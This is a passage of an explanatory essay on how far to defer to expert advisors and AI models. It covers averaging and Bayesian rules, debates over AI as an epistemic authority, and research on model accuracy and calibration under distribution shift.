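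Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, makes a different objection, that an expert who is more likely than you to be right may still be unlikely to be right. Suppose you would pick the culprit from ten suspects one time in ten, and a detective would do so four times in ten. You should prefer her answer to yours but be only 40% confident in it. Ward distinguishes strong authority, where you believe a claim as firmly as the expert professes to, from weak authority, where you treat the expert's opinion as evidence and weigh it by your evidence that the expert's conclusions tend to be true.

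Ward thinks courts should grant experts only weak authority, and uses the English murder case *R v Dallagher* to illustrate the danger of granting more. A witness who claimed expertise in ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that Dallagher's ear had left the marks on the victim's window. The judge told the jury they could convict on his evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, and the case collapsed when DNA from the marks turned out not to be Dallagher's. Ward argues that ear-print matching was so primitive at the time that the jury had no basis for being sure the witness's confidence was justified.

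Critics also object that preemption permits blind trust. Suppose a doctor who has always given you good advice tells you to take 4,000 pills every hour. If her opinion replaces all your own reasons about the dose, you seem to have no way left to notice that the advice is absurd. Zagzebski replies that you can be more confident that nobody should take so many pills than that your doctor is a good guide to your health, so you should give up your belief in her authority. On this reading, preemption requires you either to defer to the doctor or to stop regarding her as an authority on the question.

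That answer seems right, but it weakens the view, because your own reasons about the dose now help determine whether the doctor's opinion should replace them. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a related tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. The answer also helps only when the advice is absurd. If an impaired doctor prescribes twice the correct dose, most patients won't notice the error.

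### Taking a weighted average

Partial deference is often described as giving an advisor's opinion some weight, and averaging takes the word literally. With P for your credences and P′ for the advisor's, as before, your new credence in H is

w × P′(H) + (1 − w) × P(H),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. With w at 1 you adopt her opinion, and with w at 0 you ignore it.

Suppose that you and the advisor have the same evidence, and that you would adopt her credence if you were sure she was the better judge and keep your own if you were sure she wasn't. Then w, the weight you give her credence, should equal your credence that she is the better judge. The 74% credence in rain after the coin-tossing forecaster's "90%" was such an average, with w at 0.6. For other forecasters, the weight has to depend on the figure they announce.

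Averaging two advisors' opinions is a mistake when the advisors have different evidence, because the average can never be higher than both opinions or lower than both. In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, Schwarz gives the example of two investigators who have looked at different evidence about a crime and are both 80% confident that Jones did it. Averaging leaves you at 80%. But if you started at 50% and their evidence is independent, each opinion multiplies the odds of Jones's guilt by four. The odds are then 16 to 1, so you should be 94% confident.

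### Why two experts cannot both have the last word

Averaging has a deeper problem when you want to defer to each of two experts. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, imagines two forecasters, Al and Bert. You think they might disagree. If you heard only Al's forecast you would adopt it, and likewise with Bert's. If you heard both and they differed, you would take an average, with fixed weights. Writing A and B for their forecasts, your plans are

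P(rain | A = a) = a,

P(rain | B = b) = b,

P(rain | A = a and B = b) = αa + βb,

where α and β are positive and add up to 1. Gallow proves that no coherent set of credences satisfies all three equations unless you are certain that Al and Bert will agree.

To see the problem, suppose a friend saw both forecasts and remembers that each gave a chance of 1/3, but not whether it was for rain or for dry weather. Al's chance of rain is therefore either 1/3 or 2/3, and so is Bert's. You are 1/3 confident of rain if you hear only that Al says 1/3, and also if you hear that both say 1/3. Your confidence after hearing only Al's forecast is a weighted average of your confidence under each forecast Bert might have given, so you must also be 1/3 confident if Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3. But the same reasoning starting from Bert's forecast of 2/3 requires you to be 2/3 confident in that case. You can't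 be both, so you must give the case no chance of happening.

The general proof is short. Suppose Al's forecast is a. Your credence in rain is then a, and it must also equal the average of what you would think after hearing Bert's forecast as well. So

a = αa + βE(B | A = a),

which means that E(B | A = a) = a. You must expect Bert, on average, to say whatever Al says, and you must expect the same of Al given Bert's forecast. It follows that E(AB) = E(A²) and E(AB) = E(B²). Therefore

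E((A − B)²) = E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²) = 0.

A squared difference is never negative, so if its average is zero, you must be certain that the forecasts are equal.

Schwarz explains the result less formally. Suppose Al gives a surprisingly low chance of rain, such as 1%. If the two can disagree, Bert's forecast is probably higher. If you plan to move toward Bert's forecast whenever it is higher, you should already be more than 1% confident of rain after hearing only Al's.

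Gallow considers two responses. You could stop deferring fully to either forecaster when you hear only one forecast. In one of Gallow's sets of credences for the friend's example, you would be 5/12 confident of rain if you heard only Al's forecast of 1/3, and 1/2 confident if you also learned that Bert disagreed. Or you could always follow Al when the two differ, but then you could no longer defer to Bert when you hear only his forecast.

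According to Schwarz, you can defer to both the chance of an event and your own future credence in it if you are flexible about how you combine them. Suppose you learn that the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, and also what your credence in rain will be tomorrow. If your credence will be 100% because you will have seen the rain, you should be certain now. If it will be 60% because you will have learned nothing new, you should follow the chance and be 80% confident. No fixed weighting gives both answers, because the first follows your future credence entirely and the second follows the chance entirely.

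Other results narrow down how flexible the rule has to be. Wronski and Gyenis (2024), in a paper also called *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend Gallow's result to a larger class of averaging methods. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, reports Snow Zhang's proof that if the experts have only finitely many possible credences, you can't defer to both and always adopt a credence strictly between theirs when they differ. Weatherson shows that it is possible with infinitely many. In the example, one expert knows everything relevant that the other knows and more, but you don't know which one. The expert with the more extreme opinion is probably better informed, so you should give that opinion more weight.

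You can still use an average as a rough guide, but these results show that you can't set an advisor's weight from her record alone, because the right weight also depends on who else you consult and what they say.

### Treating the opinion as evidence

The third rule is to treat the advisor's announcement like any other evidence and apply Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to use with odds, where 80% confidence is odds of 4 to 1:

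new odds of rain = old odds × P(her report | rain) / P(her report | no rain).

To use the formula, you need to know how likely she was, in her present condition, to say this if it was going to rain, and how likely if it wasn't.

This approach explains when you should replace your own opinion with the advisor's. Suppose you start at 50% and then see dark clouds, which by themselves would make you 70% confident of rain. A forecaster who saw the same clouds announces 90%, and you are certain she is sober. You should be 90% confident, because her forecast already accounts for the clouds and going higher would count them twice. But suppose there is a 40% chance that she is drunk and tossing a coin between 90% and 10%. You should then be 84% confident, compared with 74% if you hadn't seen the clouds. When an advisor's judgment is in doubt, your own evidence can still matter even if she had all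 of it, because her opinion may not reflect it.

A second advisor makes the calculation harder, because you also need to know how likely she was to say the same thing given what the first one said. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%, and several forecasters, each right 80% of the time, all predict rain. The table shows how confident you should be if they work separately, and if they all rely on the same weather model and so are all right or all wrong together.

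| Forecasters who all predict rain | Always work separately | Share a model on half of days | Always share a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 82% | 80% |

If two forecasters always share a model, the second one's agreement adds nothing. If they share it half the time, her agreement adds 6 percentage points to the probability of rain, instead of the 14 it would add if they always worked separately. With sharing half the time, agreement among ten forecasters is weaker evidence of rain than agreement between two. Ten people who work separately and are each right 80% of the time will all correctly predict rain before only about one wet day in nine. So when all ten predict rain, they are probably using the same model, which is wrong one day in five.

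Advisors can also share an impairment, for example if two forecasters have been drinking at the same party. Similar training may lead two AI models to fail on the same cases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

It is often hard to know how many opinions are independent. The essay *Deferring* points out that when people in a group defer to one another without saying so, an outsider can't tell how many of them reached the view for themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople have to trust experts blindly at some point, since they need other experts to tell them whom to trust. Ward thinks this is a reason to be more skeptical. Forensic scientists, for example, may vouch for one another and appear to agree even though nobody has rigorously tested their field's main assumptions.

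### Deference without the full calculation

Few people could do these calculations for every expert they consult. Roussos points out that a strict Bayesian needs a prior opinion about every report any expert might make, including reports about things she has never considered. Someone who opens a weather app and sees a 30% chance of a hurricane in London probably had no prior opinion about how likely the app was to show that.

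Roussos proposes a simpler method, in which you don't represent the report as evidence at all. You set your credence to the expert's figure, then adjust your other beliefs to fit. If the app gives a 60% chance of rain, you make your own credence 60%. You then update your credence that you will be late for work by a rule called Jeffrey conditioning:

new P(late) = P(late | rain) × 0.6 + P(late | no rain) × 0.4.

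If you accept a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, and think you have a 50% chance of being late in rain and a 10% chance otherwise, your overall chance of being late is 34%. This calculation assumes that the forecast doesn't change your opinion of how rain affects your journey.

The method also works for other kinds of report. In one of Roussos's examples, Eva thinks she has a 4% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer. A genetic counselor tells her that the risk is about 23% for people with a certain mutation, which one person in a thousand has. Eva adopts 23% as her credence on the supposition that she has the mutation. She has learned nothing about whether she has it, so her overall estimate stays at about 4%. The method works even for the hurricane, which you hadn't considered. If you had given rain and sunshine 50% each, you would now give the hurricane 30% and rain and sunshine 35% each.

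Roussos designed the method for experts who deserve complete deference, and it cannot resolve conflicts between them. If one expert says the chance of rain is above 50% and another says it is below 60%, you can adopt the range from 50% to 60%. If one says 40% and the other says 70%, and you defer to each in turn, you end up with the figure you heard last. Roussos suggests that in such cases people average the reports first or ask the experts to agree on one.

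An impaired advisor calls for a similar preliminary step, which is to correct her figure for her expected errors before using Roussos's method.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

Philosophers have recently begun to ask whether AI systems can be authorities in the sense that preemption requires. Rico Hauswald (2025) argued for an account of epistemic authority that includes them. According to Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), Hauswald starts by observing that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify, so an authority need not be a person.

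In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems may qualify as epistemic authorities and considers AI preemptionism, the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for preemption from track records seems especially strong here, because some specialized systems are more accurate than human experts and don't get tired. But Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are also stronger for AI.

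One problem is that an authority may not have considered everything the user knows. Because an AI system is opaque and often right, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority. Human experts may reveal that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but Lange says AI systems lack such signs. This is truer of an image classifier than of a language model, which can express doubt and write out its reasoning, though a user still needs to know whether either is reliable. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained diagnosis no longer has any medical reasons for her belief.

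Lange therefore defends a total-evidence view, on which the system's output counts as one reason alongside the user's own. By default, the user should defer to a system that has shown itself to be an authority. She should withhold or reconsider her deference if

- the claim is outside the domain where people have validated the system,
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors,
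- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or
- she has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange argues that this would keep experts in practice, since they would have to watch for these conditions, and that it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for authority. Medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation come close.

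The user defers when none of the four conditions holds, so in routine cases Lange's rule has the same result as preemption. If any of them does hold, Lange gives no formula for how much the user should reduce her trust. A user with a new reason can tell the system about it and ask again, or weigh her own reasoning against the system's conclusion.

Some philosophers deny that AI systems can be authorities. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) replies to Hauswald that language models can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, and denies that a system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on it.

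Two replies from 2026 try to move beyond the question of definition. Bell argues that revising the concept of authority to include AI does little to settle when to rely on AI. Bell would keep the concept and, where the similarities are relevant, reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) answer Boisseau, who rejects the analogy between AI and human experts. They say the analogy is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust. They also say that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

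When someone is deciding how far to change her mind, the label matters less than this debate suggests. A thermometer has no beliefs and takes no responsibility, yet people rightly accept its reading. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the reliability and calibration of AI systems, which users need to know about on any of these views. Accountability may still matter indirectly. For example, a doctor who could lose her license for a careless diagnosis has a reason to admit that she has never used the scanner before.

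### When the record no longer applies

All three rules depend on a rating, and for an AI model the rating usually comes from familiar cases. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time on familiar cases and 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones. You are right 75% of the time on both kinds, your errors are independent of the model's, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The model answers yes, and you would have answered no.

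| Rule | Credence in "yes" |
|---|---|
| Replace your opinion, using the familiar record | 95% |
| Average, with 80% of the weight on the model | 81% |
| Update, certain the case is familiar | 86% |
| Update, 20% chance it is unfamiliar | 71% |
| Update, 50% chance it is unfamiliar | 53% |
| Update, certain it is unfamiliar | 33% |

If the case is unfamiliar, anyone who relies on the old record will be badly overconfident under any of the rules. Updating with the old figure is slightly worse here than averaging. Bayes' theorem helps only if the user suspects that the case is unfamiliar, since she can then adjust her confidence in proportion to the strength of her suspicion. Under Lange's rule, a user with a 20% suspicion has to decide whether that is enough to stop deferring. Her confidence will be 95% if she defers and 25% if she ignores the model, though her evidence supports 71%.

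Updating therefore works best when you can estimate how likely the case is to be unfamiliar and how badly the model performs on unfamiliar cases. When you can't, Lange's conditions are a reasonable checklist, but the condition about domains should cover the case as well as the claim. It concerns only whether the claim lies outside the validated domain. At the clinic with the new scanner, the claim that a patient has the disease is the same as before, and only the images have changed.

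Lange's user defers to an established authority by default until something counts against it. That default may also need to change, because the distribution may shift without warning. *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025), which discusses the protein-structure system AlphaFold2, proposes a stricter test. Scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have established that it is reliable in the given context. Under that test, the clinic would stop relying on the model when the new scanner arrived and start again once somebody had checked that the model worked with it. Checking takes time, and the clinic would lose good advice in the meantime if the change turned out to be harmless, so the test makes most sense where mistakes would do serious harm.

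Replacing your opinion with the model's also makes it harder to notice when the model gets worse. With the accuracies in the example, you and the model will disagree on about 28% of familiar cases and 45% of unfamiliar ones. Over many cases, you can notice a rise like that before anyone knows the right answers, but only if you keep forming your own opinion before you look at the model's. The rise means that something has changed, though it may be your own judgment that has slipped.

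## How AI reasoning and confidence change under distribution shift

The model that was right in 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones was hypothetical. Researchers have tested whether real models resemble the drunk forecaster by giving them all the facts they need and counting the remaining mistakes. They have also checked whether a model's stated confidence falls when its accuracy does.

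### Errors that remain when the model has the facts

Many AI products retrieve documents and pass them to a language model along with the user's question. A wrong answer may come from the documents or from how the model used them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by sorting questions according to whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. A model did the sorting and agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases.

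Even when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma sometimes answered wrongly, and they usually did so more often than they declined to answer. Some of these errors weren't reasoning failures, because the retrieved text contradicted the benchmark's answer key. In other cases the model had all the information it needed but failed to combine it, for example when a question required arithmetic. Joren and colleagues often couldn't identify the cause of an error.

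The larger models generally did well when the text was sufficient, and their main weakness was answering when it wasn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions with no documents and 52% with some, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that change was appropriate, because the documents often supplied the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. On these fairly simple questions, missing information was a bigger problem than bad reasoning.

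When the reasoning is harder, models can still fail most tasks after being given the information they lack. For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues had experts write 1,899 tasks around 500 long texts, whose content the experts had invented, altered or taken from obscure or very recent sources. One text, for instance, sets out the laws of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under them. Without the text, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 24%.

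In one task, the text was a manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user wanted to send hazardous material urgently with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. But the procedure it wrote instead left out a request for airspace clearance that the manual required, and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

These scores understate how often the models met individual criteria. An answer counted as a solution only if it met every criterion for the task, and tasks had about 17 criteria on average. A model that met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would solve only 24% of tasks. Formatting errors also appeared in 33% to 46% of failures, depending on the model. Still, more than half of every model's failures involved ignoring information in the prompt, at least 60% involved misusing it, and many involved both. Ignoring a fact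 in the prompt is a failure of judgment.

Later models have ranked higher, though not always by much. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20.8%, eighth of 36 models, and GPT-5.4 first.

### Familiar problems with a changed detail

A model might fail on a long manual simply because of its length. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used questions of only a sentence or two in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so answering only requires counting days.

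Nine models answered 84.9% of the original questions correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions, which people found easier. A hundred people scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Of the models' mistakes on the altered versions, 90.8% involved searching for a trick that wasn't there.

Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models did better on a riddle they had memorized but worse on its altered version. This closely resembles the case of the drunk forecaster, though the impairment is much narrower than drunkenness, since the same model can count days well when nothing in the question resembles a riddle.

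All nine models were less accurate on the altered versions, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least. None of them used extended reasoning, where a model writes out its working at length before answering, so the drop may be smaller for models as people now use them, but it probably wouldn't disappear. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) compares 11 models on well-known puzzles and altered versions of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse on the altered versions. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but didn't close the gap.

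Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a short irrelevant passage added to the original text. The passage was typically about 37 words long and changed neither the relevant facts nor the correct answer, but it lowered average accuracy from 59% to 46%, and all but one of the models did worse. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate to begin with, but they lost 11 points, compared with 14 for models that have no reasoning mode. The difference between these losses is small enough to be due to chance.

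When Akimitsu asked the models to explain their answers, the irrelevant passage cut the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%. The share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning shown barely changed, from 86% to 85%. The explanations remained fluent and coherent when they were wrong, so a user would have had little warning of the errors, whereas slurred speech can reveal that a forecaster is drunk.

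### Teams of models that lose facts

AI models that work together can lose important facts during discussion, though they might also catch one another's mistakes. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,600 medical cases from six datasets, using six systems in which AI agents discuss a case and settle on an answer. A separate model identified the facts in the agents' first proposals that a correct diagnosis depended on, then checked whether the conclusion still contained them. The systems lost between 11% and 63% of these facts, and four of the six lost more than 40%. Retrieving better documents would not have helped, because the agents had already found this information.

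Gu and colleagues also report that a correct minority gave way to a mistaken majority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the system. These figures are probably too high, because the four patterns they sorted cases into all assume that some agents started out right and others wrong, with no category for cases where every agent started out wrong. Many of those cases seem to have been counted as overruled minorities. On the hardest dataset, five of the systems got only 17% to 27% of the questions right, and 75% to 82% of their cases were counted as overruled minorities, which is nearly all of their wrong answers.

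Two people classified the failures by hand and attributed 5.9% to majority pressure on a correct minority and 19.7% to weaknesses shared by the underlying models. Discussion can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, whether the advisors are models with the same weakness or forecasters who have been drinking at the same party. Discussion also contributed little to the successes, since in 69% of them the agents had all been right from the start.

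### How researchers compute calibration error

To find out whether confidence keeps up with accuracy, researchers often use a measure called expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

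where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 28 (70%) are right. The gap is 10 points in both bins, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

ECE ignores the direction of the gaps. This model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. A separate measure, overconfidence, is average confidence minus overall accuracy. Here it is 78% − 76%, or 2 points, which makes the model look almost perfectly calibrated.

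### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues reported that models' calibration gets worse as inputs move further from the training data. Current language models state their confidence in words or numbers and are trained on far broader data than those earlier models, so the finding needed testing again.

Research mathematics provides an extreme test because there were no published answers for a model to remember. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give the chance for each. The model then spent up to three weeks working on them. An audit removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was defective. The results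 for the remaining 87 were as follows.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 90.0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of problems, is 51 points, so the ECE is 0.51. The model's estimates add up to about 54 solved problems, but it solved nine. The estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to work on. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one would have the higher estimate about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

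The gap was probably wider because the model chose the problems itself. Anyone who picks the projects that look most promising will tend to pick ones they have overrated. The model may overestimate by less than 51 points when somebody else chooses the problem.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller on more ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the harder sets, such as logic problems from law school admission tests, and most were underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence, so confidence doesn't fall far enough when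 questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the type of question by giving models a person's sex and minimum age and asking them to guess the age at death. The models also had to state their chance of being within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. In the hardest version, the average stated chance was 34.2%, while the true chance, according to life tables, was 9.6%. Reasoning models and ordinary chat models guessed about equally well, but the reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. For each 10-point fall in the best achievable score, overconfidence grew by about 2 points in the reasoning models and 7 in the chat models.

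In that test, a model could see from the question that a one-year margin was harder to hit than a 20-year margin. Most real shifts come with no such cue. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares answers to questions whose supporting evidence was either clean or buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always stated at least 90% confidence. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence in both conditions, but 83% were right with clean evidence and 81% with buried evidence. This drop in accuracy was too small to test how the model's confidence would respond to a large one, but its confidence was far too high even with clean evidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

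Models differ just as much within a single subject. On chemistry questions, *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that many of 12 leading models stated 99% to 100% confidence but were right only 56% to 72% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence matched its accuracy, at 83.8%, and its expected calibration error was 0.027. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers 15 models and 200 questions, the same model had the best score for its probabilities but was consistently underconfident. The most accurate model in that benchmark was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

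A well-calibrated model can still reason badly. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest falls in accuracy on the altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest, was among the models whose answers about chemistry expressed near-certainty. Someone choosing between them would therefore need to rate reasoning and confidence separately, using questions like the ones they plan to ask.

The evidence on whether reasoning improves calibration is mixed. Reasoning was associated with better calibration in the life-expectancy test, and *ConfidenceBench* reports that more reasoning effort generally helped. But *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that three open-weight models became worse calibrated when the same prompt asked them to reason through a problem and state their confidence. It also found that the models' internal activity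 contained a signal of whether an answer was right, separate from the signal that set the stated confidence. Using the correctness signal to adjust the confidence signal improved calibration. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from how models report their confidence rather than from a lack of information about their own accuracy.

Akimitsu's experiment measured how difficult models thought each problem was, although the paper's title suggests that irrelevant material makes them more confident. Models rated problems with an irrelevant passage added 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, which could be chance (p = 0.07). Accuracy fell most on the problems they had rated easiest, by 18 points, compared with 6 on those they had rated hardest. Part of that difference arose because models already failed many of the hardest problems every time, so they could not do worse on them.

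### Random error, systematic bias and overconfidence

When a model does worse on unfamiliar cases, how a user should respond depends on the kind of error it makes. Random errors vary from one attempt to the next, so asking again can help. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on each attempt at a yes-or-no question, and its attempts are independent. If you ask five times and take the majority answer, that answer will be right about 84% of the time. But if the model gets the same 70% of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, the majority answer will still be right only 70% of the time.

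*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides models' errors into a part that stays the same across attempts and a part that varies. In open-weight models, both parts were larger on questions that led to longer reasoning, and the varying part made up a larger share of the total. This suggests that repeated attempts may help most on questions that need long reasoning.

Checking whether a model repeats its answer would not have helped much with Akimitsu's irrelevant passage. The models answered each question five times with the passage and five times without it, at a setting that keeps random variation low, and they changed their answers about as rarely in both cases. With the passage, models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent but less accurate, so a user who took consistency as a sign of reliability would have trusted some of the wrong answers more.

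The riddle errors are also systematic, but a listener can correct for them because their direction is known. The models looked for a trick in 83% of the genuine riddles and 50% of the altered ones. If half of the riddle-like questions a listener asks contain a trick, a trick answer will be the right approach about 62% of the time, and a literal answer about 74% of the time. The listener should therefore discount trick answers more than literal ones, just as they should discount "90%" more than "10%" from a forecaster who always says 90% when drunk.

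Correcting for a model's overconfidence means lowering its stated confidence, but the right reduction for one set of questions may be wrong for another. Subtracting 16 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence would have worked well whether the evidence was clean or buried. The same subtraction would have lowered Sol Ultra's average estimate for the conjectures from 62% to 46%, still far above the true rate of 10%.

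More sophisticated corrections can fail in the same way. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence partly from how often a model's answers agree. One version also used the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced. That version was well calibrated on data like those used to set it up, but when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, it did worse than the raw probabilities.

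A few questions with known answers from a new dataset can be enough to fix a confidence threshold that fails there. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) sets a threshold for when a small model should answer rather than abstain, aiming to keep errors below a chosen rate. For two models, thresholds set on an easier dataset allowed several times the intended error rate on a harder one. A third model, about equally accurate on both datasets, stayed close to the target. Resetting the thresholds with 25 such questions from the harder dataset brought errors back under control in every case, though the models then answered fewer questions.

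Calibration learned in training can also carry over to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models trained on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Their calibration also improved on general knowledge and advanced science questions, although it remained imperfect.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a large model

Some models do very well on problems they can't have seen. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, whose test puzzles were not public. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unstated rule for changing colored grids, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The nine conjectures that Sol Ultra settled are stronger evidence, because nobody had published a solution to any of them and a computer checked the proofs.

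Opus 5 scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest score at the time. In this benchmark, the solver has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The model may cope with new puzzles of a familiar type but struggle when the type is new, or the games may simply be harder. We can't tell which from the scores alone. The conjectures and the *CL-bench* tasks raise the same problem. The riddle experiment largely avoids it, because people found the altered versions easier.

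Researchers also disagree about what should count as outside a large model's training. The training data cover much of the internet, and developers seldom publish them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to define unfamiliar data for such models, and avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors. Misspelled words are then certain to be new to the model, and the experimenters can control the size of the shift by changing how many words they misspell. The experiment is clean, but large models have been trained on many misspellings, so misspelled words would not be a distribution shift for them.

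Researchers can more easily ensure that a large model hasn't seen the answer to a question than that it hasn't seen similar questions. To rule out remembered answers, Dou and colleagues had experts invent material, and Akimitsu kept the economics problems off the internet. But a fictional country's laws still resemble real laws, and a new problem about monopoly resembles old ones. Whether such a case counts as outside the training data depends on whether one compares its wording, its subject or the method needed to solve it.

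Distance from the training data may not be the right thing to measure. Fascendini and colleagues describe their altered riddles as outside the models' training, and the exact wording probably was. But the models went wrong because the questions closely resembled riddles they had memorized. A question about a cowboy that didn't resemble a famous riddle would have been further from the training data and easier to answer.

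An easier question for someone deciding whether to rely on a model is how closely the new case resembles the cases used to measure the model's accuracy. The resemblance may have to be very close, since changing a few words in each riddle made the models much less accurate.

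## Estimating an AI model's reliability on unfamiliar cases

When the clinic installs its new scanner, it has the new images and the model's answers straight away, but it may not learn for months which patients were ill. Until then, it has to estimate the model's accuracy from the old test results and what it can observe about the new cases.

### Reweighting the test results

Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. Its developers test it on 1,000 cases, of which 900 are easy. It scores

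0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

A user who knows that only 30% of her own cases are easy should expect

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%.

Another way to get the same answer is to weight each test case by how common its kind is in use, divided by how common it was in the test. An easy case gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, and a hard case gets 0.7/0.1, or 7. The 855 correct answers to easy cases then count as 285 and the 60 correct answers to hard cases count as 420, for a total of 705 out of 1,000. Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general version, which weights each case by the ratio of the new to the old frequency of all its measured features taken together. That ratio is hard to estimate for many features at once, so the weights can instead be based on a few groups of cases that matter to the model's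 errors.

The new estimate is much less certain than the old one because it depends mainly on the 100 hard cases. Luck in choosing those cases could easily have moved the 60% by ten points either way, which would move the 70.5% by seven.

Reweighting fails if the test contained no cases of a kind that the user has. Suppose that 30% of the user's cases are easy, 50% are hard and 20% are in a language that the developers never tested. The weight for that last group would be 0.2 divided by zero. The easy and hard cases contribute 28.5 and 30 percentage points to overall accuracy, and the untested cases could contribute anything from 0 to 20, so the user can conclude only that accuracy lies between 58.5% and 78.5%.

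The calculation also fails if the model's accuracy within a kind has changed. If the user's hard cases are harder than the developers' and the model gets only 40% of them right, its true accuracy will be 56.5%, but the calculation will still give 70.5%. Dividing the cases into finer kinds makes such a change less likely, but leaves fewer test cases for measuring accuracy on each kind.

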